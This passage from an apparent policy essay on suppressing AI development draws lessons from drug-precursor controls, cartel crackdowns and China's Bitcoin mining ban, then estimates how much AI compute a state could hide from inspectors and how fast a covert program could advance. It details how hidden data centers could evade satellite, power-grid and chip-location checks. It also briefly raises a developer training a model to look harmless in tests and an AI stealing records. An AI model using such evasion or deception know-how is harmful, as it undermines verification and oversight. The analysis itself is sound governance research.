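*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of similar attempts to restrict drug ingredients. It judged 14 of 37 measures effective and the other 23 ineffective. The table lists some of the most effective.

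| Measure | Drug | Largest effects | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on chemical sales, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| The same law | Cocaine | Price up 36%, seizures down 28% | 1–2 years |
| Closure of two US suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20% | 4–18 months |
| US rule on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
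| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Past-month use in the US down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine makers usually recover faster because they can change recipes, substitute other chemicals and move their laboratories more easily. Cocaine and heroin makers have fewer substitutes. The successful measures all took away an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. Many of the failed measures restricted chemicals that producers did not use, or small purchases that large producers never made.

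Some of these effects may be overestimated. Nearly half of the studies have the same lead author, 20 of the 26 are about the United States, and in seven the reviewers saw a high risk that some other event had influenced the results. The review counts the closures and a federal ephedrine law that also took effect in 1995 as separate successes, though they may have caused much of the same drop. The 2006 cocaine result came just as Mexico started its campaign against traffickers. The reviewers suggest checking that result in other countries, which all get their cocaine from South America and should have seen a similar shortage.

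Producers also changed their methods, which a recovery time does not measure. Between 2004 and 2006, many US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the main ingredient of methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent, but found no change in consumption. A later study by Freylejer and Orr, described by Giommoni and colleagues, explains why. The laws more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but imports from Mexico replaced much of the lost output and prevented between 62 and 83 percent of the expected price rise.

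Mexico banned the same ingredients in 2008, and its producers switched to a different recipe. Chemists have since created unlisted substances whose main purpose is to be converted into a banned ingredient. According to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, the price of a pure gram in DEA purchases fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56 to 92 percent. The controls had caused several shortages, but the industry afterward was larger and its product cheaper than before.

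### Who takes over

Nobody has measured how careful drug traffickers are, so researchers usually study violence instead. Violence is a poor measure of carelessness, because a violent trafficker can still be very careful about secrecy or quality.

In Mexico the crackdown clearly made the trade more violent. Dell found 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 inhabitants after a narrow PAN victory than after a narrow defeat. In more than 85 percent of drug-related killings nationwide, traffickers killed other traffickers. The evidence suggests that rivals were trying to seize towns where arrests had weakened the group in control. They ran little risk of punishment, since fewer than one in five Mexican homicides led to an arrest.

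In a 2015 study, Gabriela Calderón and three colleagues compared places where the government had captured or killed a cartel leader with a weighted combination of similar places where it had not. Killings among traffickers rose, mostly in the first six months. Killings in the rest of the population also rose, and that increase lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to raise violence only in towns on the transport network. Part of the increase might have happened anyway, because the government did not catch leaders at random and may have had better information in places where a cartel was already breaking up.

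The number of major trafficking groups in Mexico rose from 6 in 2007 to 16 by 2011, as groups split over who should lead them. The Zetas, one of the best known, began as the armed guards of the Gulf cartel. Mexico arrested the cartel's leader in 2003 and extradited him to the United States in 2007. The Zetas broke away in 2010 and became one of the most violent groups in the country.

This is only partly a selection effect. Some of the groups that gained ground had existed before and had escaped arrest. But much of the extra violence came from groups reacting to the gap that an arrest had left. That reaction belongs to the other term of the Price equation, the change in the survivors. Local cells already made most day-to-day decisions, so that no captured trafficker could reveal much. That structure helped the groups survive arrests but also made them easier to split.

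Colombia had almost the opposite experience. Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, was the most visible trafficker in the world, largely because he was so reckless. His men bombed an airliner and murdered politicians. After police killed him in 1993 and arrested the leaders of the rival Cali cartel in 1995, many small groups took over the cocaine trade. They were harder to find, and most of them avoided open war with the state. Cocaine kept flowing, but Escobar's removal probably left a less reckless group of traffickers. The four-program example gave the same result when its caution values were reversed.

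Alcohol Prohibition gives more direct evidence about how careful the remaining sellers are. Established brewers and distillers had reputations to protect and buildings that inspectors knew. They closed or turned to soft drinks, ice cream and malt syrup, while bootleggers took over their customers. In 1930 two men in Boston were selling Jamaica ginger, a medicine that many people bought for its alcohol. Federal rules required it to contain so much ginger that it was hard to drink, and inspectors checked by boiling off the liquid and weighing what was left. The men replaced most of the ginger with an industrial chemical that passed this test. They thought it was harmless, but it paralyzed tens of thousands of people.

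The two men chose the chemical because it fooled the inspectors, and they did little to find out whether it was safe. An AI developer under inspection could have a similar motive to train a model to look harmless in a test. But this was one disaster in a trade with thousands of bootleggers, and legal medicine makers of the time also poisoned people. In 1937 an American company sold a legal drug dissolved in a toxic liquid, which killed more than a hundred people.

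After the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine ingredients in 2009, arrests and poisonings did not fall. Researchers suggested that better-organized criminal groups had taken over the trade and were buying ingredients in neighboring countries. Small American laboratories lost their market to large Mexican producers in much the same way. In both cases, the producers who stayed had money, suppliers abroad and experience of smuggling. This suggests that states and large companies would be more likely than amateurs to keep developing AI under a ban.

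### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest of these cases to the suppression of AI, because it also restricts a use of computers. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose transactions go into a shared record. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions by using specialized computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. These computers need a lot of electricity, so miners settle where power is cheap. China had about three-quarters of the world's hashrate in 2019 and a little under half in April 2021.

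Chinese authorities began closing cryptocurrency mining sites in May and June 2021, citing financial risk and environmental harm, and banned mining outright that September. The best-known figures on what followed come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share out the winnings. A pool can see the internet address of each machine that connects to it. According to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*, four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) gave Cambridge totals by country, and the researchers treated the pools' members as a sample of all miners.

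This method has two problems. The four pools handle only part of the world's mining, and three of them had Chinese roots, so their members may not be typical. Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a proxy, a computer in another country that passes on their traffic. Cambridge's data suggested that Chinese miners had used foreign proxies until they felt safe, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

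China's measured Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021. Forkast reported that it reached 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September. Miners could not have built that much capacity in a month, so either they had kept their machines running behind proxies, or they had switched them off and then back on.

The world's total hashrate helps decide between these explanations, because miners cannot disguise it with a proxy. Anyone can calculate it from how quickly miners add new batches to the record. It fell by roughly half between the middle of May and early July. China had held a little under half, so at the lowest point nearly all Chinese machines must have been off or on their way out of the country, and only a small part of the industry can have been mining in secret. By September some miners had probably restarted, and others had stopped hiding their addresses.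 The ban therefore stopped most mining in China for a few weeks, and the covert industry grew afterwards.

Many of the machines went abroad. By January 2022 the United States had 37.84 percent of the hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), up from about 17 percent in April 2021. Kazakhstan's share also jumped, until its power grid could not meet the demand and the government cut miners off. The worldwide hashrate was back at its old peak by about the end of 2021, little more than half a year after the crackdown.

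Bitcoin's own rules sped up this recovery. The network issues a fixed number of new coins about every ten minutes, however many miners there are, and adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to keep that pace. When the Chinese machines shut down, the difficulty fell 28 percent in a single adjustment, the largest drop ever. Every miner still running then earned more coins for the same electricity. AI has no such mechanism, but customers and investors who lose one developer would probably turn to another.

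In Cambridge's latest country figures, for January 2022, China had 21.11 percent of Bitcoin mining, the second-largest share in the world. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, ranked China third with about 14 percent. It also reported that cheap power and spare data-center space were drawing miners back. Both estimates rely on what mining pools know about their members, so they may miss well-hidden miners.

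China's ban got rid of the large mining farms and left a smaller, more scattered industry. Underground miners told reporters that they spread their machines over several sites and bought power directly from small plants outside the main grid, where a large user would stand out less. If China's aim was to cut its own mining and electricity use, the ban partly succeeded. It did almost nothing to reduce mining worldwide, because other countries allowed it.

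### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to hide because each machine makes its guesses alone, so a hundred machines in ten barns earn as much as a hundred in one hall. The chips that train a leading AI model have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Scattered chips are therefore much less useful for training, although a developer could still run copies of a finished model on them.

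Most drug trades also have many sellers. Police can arrest thousands of dealers and others will replace them, since the work needs little training. Only a few developers can build the most advanced AI systems, and they depend on a limited number of experts. If a strike removed the three leading developers, no large pool of equally capable developers could replace them, but each remaining developer would matter far more than one remaining drug dealer.

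Illegal drugs also pay for themselves, because customers keep buying at higher prices and their money funds the next shipment. Dell cites a study finding that the US multiplied the number of people in prison for drug offenses by 15 between 1980 and 2000, while the price of cocaine rose by only 5 to 15 percent. Using a common estimate of how buyers respond to price, she calculated that the price increase reduced demand by at most 7.5 percent. A covert AI program can't openly sell its product, and would have to spend billions of dollars before it had one. It needs a sponsor, most likely a government, that can fund it for years with no income in return. Few such sponsors exist, but a frightened government may persist longer than any market would.

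AI development differs from the drug trade most in its inputs. In Caulkins's price data, methamphetamine costs about $4 a gram when bought by the pound and $46 when bought as a single gram. Most of the final price pays for distribution and risk, so a trafficker who loses a shipment can replace it cheaply. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines from a single Dutch company.

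The 1995 closures are therefore a better guide to an attack on chip supply than most drug enforcement is, because they also hit a few suppliers of something every producer needed. Methamphetamine makers recovered in 18 months because chemical companies all over the world made the same ingredients or similar ones. Nobody could replace the leading chip factories that quickly. An attack on chip supply would probably cause a delay of at least about 18 months, unless surviving developers had enough chips in storage or found methods that needed far fewer.

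A drug policy that halves consumption saves lives even if the other half continues, so researchers rightly report averages. None of these studies measured the most dangerous participant who stayed in the trade. That gap matters more for AI if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If the danger instead grows with the number of developers and how fast they work, cutting activity by a third would be worthwhile, as it was with alcohol.

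## How much AI computing power could be hidden

The factories that make advanced AI chips are few and fairly easy for outsiders to monitor, but the chips already shipped are in buildings all over the world. The size of a covert AI program depends on how many of those chips its owner can hide and run without attracting attention. Running chips in secret is harder than storing them, because a large data center uses as much electricity as a town.

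Inspectors can track chips from the factory to the buyer or search for the data centers that house them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend relying mainly on tracking chips. Few companies make them, and a secret data center may be hard to find. Engineers are also getting better at linking distant sites, so several small data centers may be able to do the work of a large one.

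The methods differ in the size of site they can find and in how much help they need from the host state, meaning the country where the chips are.

| Method | Size of site it can find | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Any size, but they often give only the buyer | Nothing, if chip makers and their governments help |
| Satellite images | About 10 megawatts and up | Nothing |
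| Aircraft and drones | About the same, in finer detail | Permission to fly over |
| Electricity records | 10 megawatts stands out, but not as an AI site | Help from power companies |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Can confirm a suspected site, even underground | Access to the ground nearby |
| Inspections | Any size, once inspectors know where to go | Entry to the building |
| Informants | Any size, but small sites employ fewer people | Nothing, though legal protection helps |

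### Following the chips

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. These companies' production figures give a rough total of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the total at 20.2 million, using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

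Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, a figure they judged rather than counted. They call the units chips, but the total is probably in H100-equivalents, because other Epoch AI figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

They treat a million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster (a group of chips that work together). If the missing chips belong to hundreds of universities and small firms, the real limit is much lower. But a million may be too low for a government that controls its country's companies. Such a government could order a company that bought 500,000 chips to hand some over, and the purchase record wouldn't show where they went.

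Much more is publicly known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the world's chips, about 3 million, to particular data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research, then use images, permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), for example, gives 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska.

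Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a government with spies and customs records should be able to find far more than 15 percent. Epoch AI also acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. But someone planning a strike needs addresses, and a private group attempting a pivotal act without a government's help might start with little more than Epoch AI's map, unless its AI could steal better records.

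### Finding the buildings

A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, which its owner has to remove. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with the servers and network switches around them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent for smaller sites. The table shows how well they think satellite images can identify undisguised sites of different sizes.

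| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Visible as a data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or supermarket | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | No |

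Data centers below 10 megawatts are much harder to detect because they use the same kinds of cooling as many other businesses. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, and a building that small rarely has a cooling tower. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings.

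The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

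Sites of any size are harder to detect when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. As chips improve, 10 megawatts will also support more compute. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At the site's present efficiency, 10 megawatts can run about 8,400 H100-equivalents. At the projected efficiency, it could run about 23,000, so a search that was just good enough in 2026 would miss sites with nearly three times as much computing power in 2028.

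Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with details as small as 3.5 meters. The company claims that heat from the cooling systems and substations reveals the site's activity in near real time. But the mine is one of the largest in the country and was already well known, so the image doesn't show whether the method could find a small or disguised site.

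A data center's electricity records show an almost level load day and night, which is unusual for an office building but normal for a smelter, a paper mill or a cold-storage warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Above one megawatt, the number of data centers is between 1,325 and 30,000, and many hospitals and hotels use as much power. Grid records also leave out sites that generate their own electricity.

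Combining detection methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. If satellite images and electricity records each independently revealed half of the hidden sites, together they would reveal three-quarters.

Outsiders can't easily see the network traffic of a training run, because most of it stays inside the data center. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one, because someone has to place them nearby. Teague and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that data centers on the seabed are possible but a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground or disguised sites on land.

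### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can check a site of any size if the host state lets them in. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately, but most of the technical methods in their report need years of research.

Chips could also help verify their own location. Signals take time to travel, so a chip that answers a server within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to it. Replies to several servers would give an approximate position. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists such changes to chip design, along with controls on the movement of chips, as ways to verify what AI developers do. But most existing chips lack the necessary protection against tampering, and someone who extracted the secret key that identifies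 a chip could fake its location. Old chips without such hardware would not report anything, so a covert program might prefer them.

Informants may matter more than any of this technology. Insiders and spies exposed most of the hidden nuclear and biological programs whose discovery is on record, and a large AI data center also needs people who know what it is for. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the system had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such failures by hand, for example by cleaning or reseating a cable connection.

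Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews would probably be effective, but nobody has measured how often they would expose a covert AI site. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a whistleblower program for chip smuggling and suggested that US intelligence agencies make collecting information on export control violations a top priority.

### The estimate in AI 2040: Plan A

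In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, published the most detailed public estimate of how much compute a state could hide. The estimate accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. The researchers think that people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

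For the agreement to work, each country has to know where nearly all of the other's AI chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the scenario team's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. The blog's author contributed some of the scenario's text, so his account is not independent.

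In the July 2026 version of its covert project supplement, released with the scenario, the team estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts secretly diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies equally competently.

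The supplement's median estimate is that a state could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents before the agreement starts. That is 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide in the scenario at the start of 2029. The scenario's own covert program has only about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. The estimate does not account for the chance that someone later discovers a covert program. The team thinks someone would very probably discover one with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it is less sure about that.

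The two published figures are easy to confuse. Astral Codex Ten uses 98.5 percent for both the world's chips and China's, which suggests that about 1.5 percent of China's compute could go missing. The supplement's range is a share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If China's share were the same when the agreement started, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding about 15 percent of China's.

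The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert programs and remain substantially uncertain. They think more research could improve the estimate considerably. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its compute, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. He also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential parts of the system don't exist yet. His point about declarations is serious, because nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 checked what the government had declared and missed the rest.

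Even a small percentage of the world's AI compute could be a lot, because the total is growing so fast. One percent was about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and reaches 2 million by 2029 in the scenario. The team worries much less about scattered consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the team's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for a government to enlist secretly.

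### What chip smuggling shows

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite these controls, smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's.

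Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method took alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use such sellers, which gave about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

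The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million worth arrived there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

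The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. In a much smaller case that ended in a plea deal, prosecutors believed that 1,776 H100s had reached China.

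The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and a million at 10 percent. A 2024 estimate by CNAS and a later one by the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly similar to Epoch AI's, but they only weakly confirm it, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method and ChinaTalk built on its result.

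Trade records capture only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because its records covered only six months and it counted only chips that the documents named. US rules require exporters to trace the final user, but according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), enforcement still has gaps, especially among chip resellers.

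Large orders can attract more attention. One order worth $120 million triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. Detection can also be slow to stop the trade. In *Written Testimony* to the US Congress, Gregory Allen described eight smuggling networks that journalists had interviewed in 2024. Each had provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, and Allen said the networks were still active in 2025.

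At about 3 percent of world compute, the smuggled total is more than twice the top of Plan A's range. But the comparison makes hiding look easier than it is, because most of these smugglers had to evade only US export controls. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, and dealers there talked to reporters and advertised online. Many of the chips may be in ordinary data centers, which satellites can easily see even if there is no record of the sale. Plan A also assumes much stricter controls that China would help run. But the smugglers were mostly commercial traders, and a government preparing for an agreement could put far more money and secrecy into diverting chips.

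Smuggling also complicates the count of the world's chips. If the 1.12 million attributed to China are mostly legal imports and Chinese-made chips, most of the smuggled ones are probably among the million with unknown owners. Much of that million may therefore already be in commercial use in China, which would leave far fewer chips for a secret program.

### After an attack

A government that has just lost data centers to an attack has little reason to declare the rest, admit inspectors or share electricity records. Iran's case suggests that evidence can disappear quickly, since inspectors could no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium by November 2025, five months after the first bombing. Plan A's estimate assumes almost the opposite, that both governments are opening their data centers to each other.

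Some evidence would survive because it is outside the attacked country. Chip makers would have their sales records, customs offices in other countries would have shipping data, and anyone could compare new satellite images with old ones. But sales records show only where a chip went first, so they become less useful each time an owner moves it. A wider war that reached the chip makers could destroy some of these records, though banks and shipping companies would probably have partial copies.

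The attacker would also have trouble counting the chips it had destroyed. An image of a collapsed roof doesn't show how many chips were underneath, or whether the owner had moved some out beforehand. Critch's argument about threats applies here, since an owner who expects an attack might start moving chips long before it comes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and has secretly diverted 1 percent of them, or 20,000. A strike destroys 80 percent of the known chips and leaves 396,000. If the owners move half of these to secret locations before the attacker strikes again, the hidden total rises to 218,000. The country has about a fifth of its original compute, but the hidden part is about eleven times as large as before. If the owners move only a tenth of the surviving chips, the hidden total is about 60,000. The attacker would therefore have to use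 satellites and informants to watch the country especially closely in the days after a strike.

Those chips are of little use unless they are running, and running 218,000 of them would take about 220 to 330 megawatts. A single site of that size would be conspicuous. Sites too small for satellites to notice would have to number in the dozens, each with its own staff and heavy power supply. If there were 30 sites and each had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 79 percent, but on average only one or two would be. An attacker could therefore become fairly sure that a hidden program existed but still be unable to destroy most of it. How useful such scattered chips would be for training depends on how well engineers can link them.

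An attacker might accept weaker evidence than the parties to an agreement would. Plan A's range covers what a state could hide without giving the other side *unambiguous* evidence, but a government that is already bombing data centers may act on suspicion. It would then hit more hidden sites but also more ordinary buildings. Suppose 1,000 buildings of the right size include 10 hidden AI sites, and a search flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and 5 percent of the others. The search would produce about 58 targets, of which only 9 are AI sites. The other 49 or so might include hospitals and cold-storage warehouses.

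The hidden stock would be hard to replenish if the suppressor controlled the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for the old ones. Old chips fail over time, and a hidden program would have to replace them from storage or smugglers. If the attack had instead destroyed the chip factories, the world's stock could not grow until someone rebuilt them. Surviving chips would then be worth more, giving smugglers and their customers a stronger reason to keep trading.

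## How fast a hidden AI program could advance

A government that hides several hundred thousand chips still has to build powerful AI with them before anyone finds them. The fourth link of the displacement claim is that a hidden program could reach the lead, either by advancing quickly or by keeping its old pace while a suppressor destroys the programs ahead of it.

### What sets the pace

AI developers use compute to train new models, to run experiments that may lead to better methods, and to run existing models that help with the research. A developer with fewer chips can do less of all three. Better algorithms make up for missing chips, and a hidden program can discover such algorithms itself or read about them in published papers.

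Copied model weights give a hidden program a better starting point but don't speed up its later progress. A country that has just lost its data centers probably still has copies of its own models, and its spies may have stolen others. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the files can run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy them easily. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. In the AI 2040 scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, regulated data centers have such slow outside connections that stealing a model would take decades. For two terabytes to take twenty years, operators would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 25 kilobits per second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem.

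Secrecy also makes it harder to gather people and equipment. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national AI project could speed up the growth of compute by two years, but a covert program can't advertise jobs or put all its chips in one place. Secrecy seems to have slowed the nuclear programs that Narang studied.

AI systems that do AI research could replace some of the missing staff. Many researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up the next. AI systems need no recruiting, and they can't defect to a foreign intelligence service and expose the program, as staff of many hidden weapons programs did. But they run on the same scarce chips as the experiments, so a program that relies on them depends even more on compute.

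### Why the AI Futures Project expects a slow program

The scenario's hidden Chinese program has 1/400 of the world's compute at the start of 2029, about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million. Only about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, so the program has 1/200 as much as all the open researchers together. Those researchers work for competing companies, however, and the scenario's authors compare the program with a single leading company. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of them said a covert project would have about 1/30 of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement.

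Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a hidden program would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower its rivals. The project gives the scenario's covert program a less than 10 percent chance of success, because it must both advance quickly enough and stay undetected. The author who answered Mowshowitz's readers gave about a 10 percent chance to a narrower event, in which a covert program builds AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. He also gave about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would break down or badly weaken by then.

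In the scenario, the pause begins in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would have arrived in an unrestricted race, yet the covert program seemed to need until about 2044. One baffled reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when the plan makes nearly all research public. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert program has far less of it.

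In a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the team gives its best guess that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8. A slowdown smaller than the cut in compute is plausible, because researchers with fewer chips would drop their least promising experiments first. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, then

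slowdown ≈ (compute ratio)^0.78,

where 0.78 is the power to which 10 must be raised to give 6. With 30 times less compute, the hidden program is about 14 times slower. One year of work takes 14 years, which gives 2044 if it starts in 2030. The same calculation with the ends of the range gives 6 and 22 years.

This agrees surprisingly well with the date that puzzled the reader, but it is much simpler than the project's model, which also includes leaked algorithms. The wide range is more informative than the central figure, because six years would be fast enough to finish before 2040 and 22 would probably be too slow to matter. In their introduction to an interview about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox write that a covert program using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This fairly summarizes the project's view, although the project is less certain about how slow the program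 would be.

### Objections to the estimate

The most serious objection is that somebody might discover a far more efficient way to build AI. One participant in the discussion of the scenario thought researchers would probably publish a method that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that watching large data centers would then accomplish little. The researcher Steven Byrnes has predicted that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use such a method once it is known.

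Another reader roughly estimated that 500,000 H100-equivalents have as much raw computing power as 500,000 to 2 million human brains, assuming a brain performs about a million billion operations per second. Although estimates for the brain vary enormously, a hidden program of this size would probably have enough raw computing power for human-level AI but lack the right method.

The scenario's author answered that sudden improvements needing much less compute than the leaders use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. This is a reasonable argument that such an improvement is unlikely, but it is weak for a period when AI systems might do much of the thinking.

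The project tries to limit the damage from leaked methods by steering the open developers toward progress through more chips, because a covert program can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. Some methods are also hard to transfer, including those that work only at large scale, those tailored to particular hardware, and huge collections of practice tasks for training. One commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The project lists the link between large experiments and software progress as a subject that still needs research.

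More efficient hardware could also help a small program. A commenter on the project's blog expects new kinds of chips, which compute with physical processes instead of simulating them digitally, to become much more efficient and start spreading between 2030 and 2035. He thought that if laboratory examples scaled up, a leading model of today could run on 20 watts. He did not show that they would scale up, and a covert program would still have to obtain the new chips after the agreement placed chip factories under inspection.

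Meanwhile, the program's old chips would wear out. One participant understood that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If only half of the remaining chips failed every five years, a hidden stock of 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 in ten years. The program would then need algorithms four times as efficient to keep the effective compute it started with.

A government may attempt a covert program even if it is unlikely to succeed. Another commenter on the project's blog argued that China would gain from an agreement that slowed the United States, whether or not its secret program succeeded. If so, covert programs may be more common than their chances of success suggest, though not faster.

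### Better algorithms and open models

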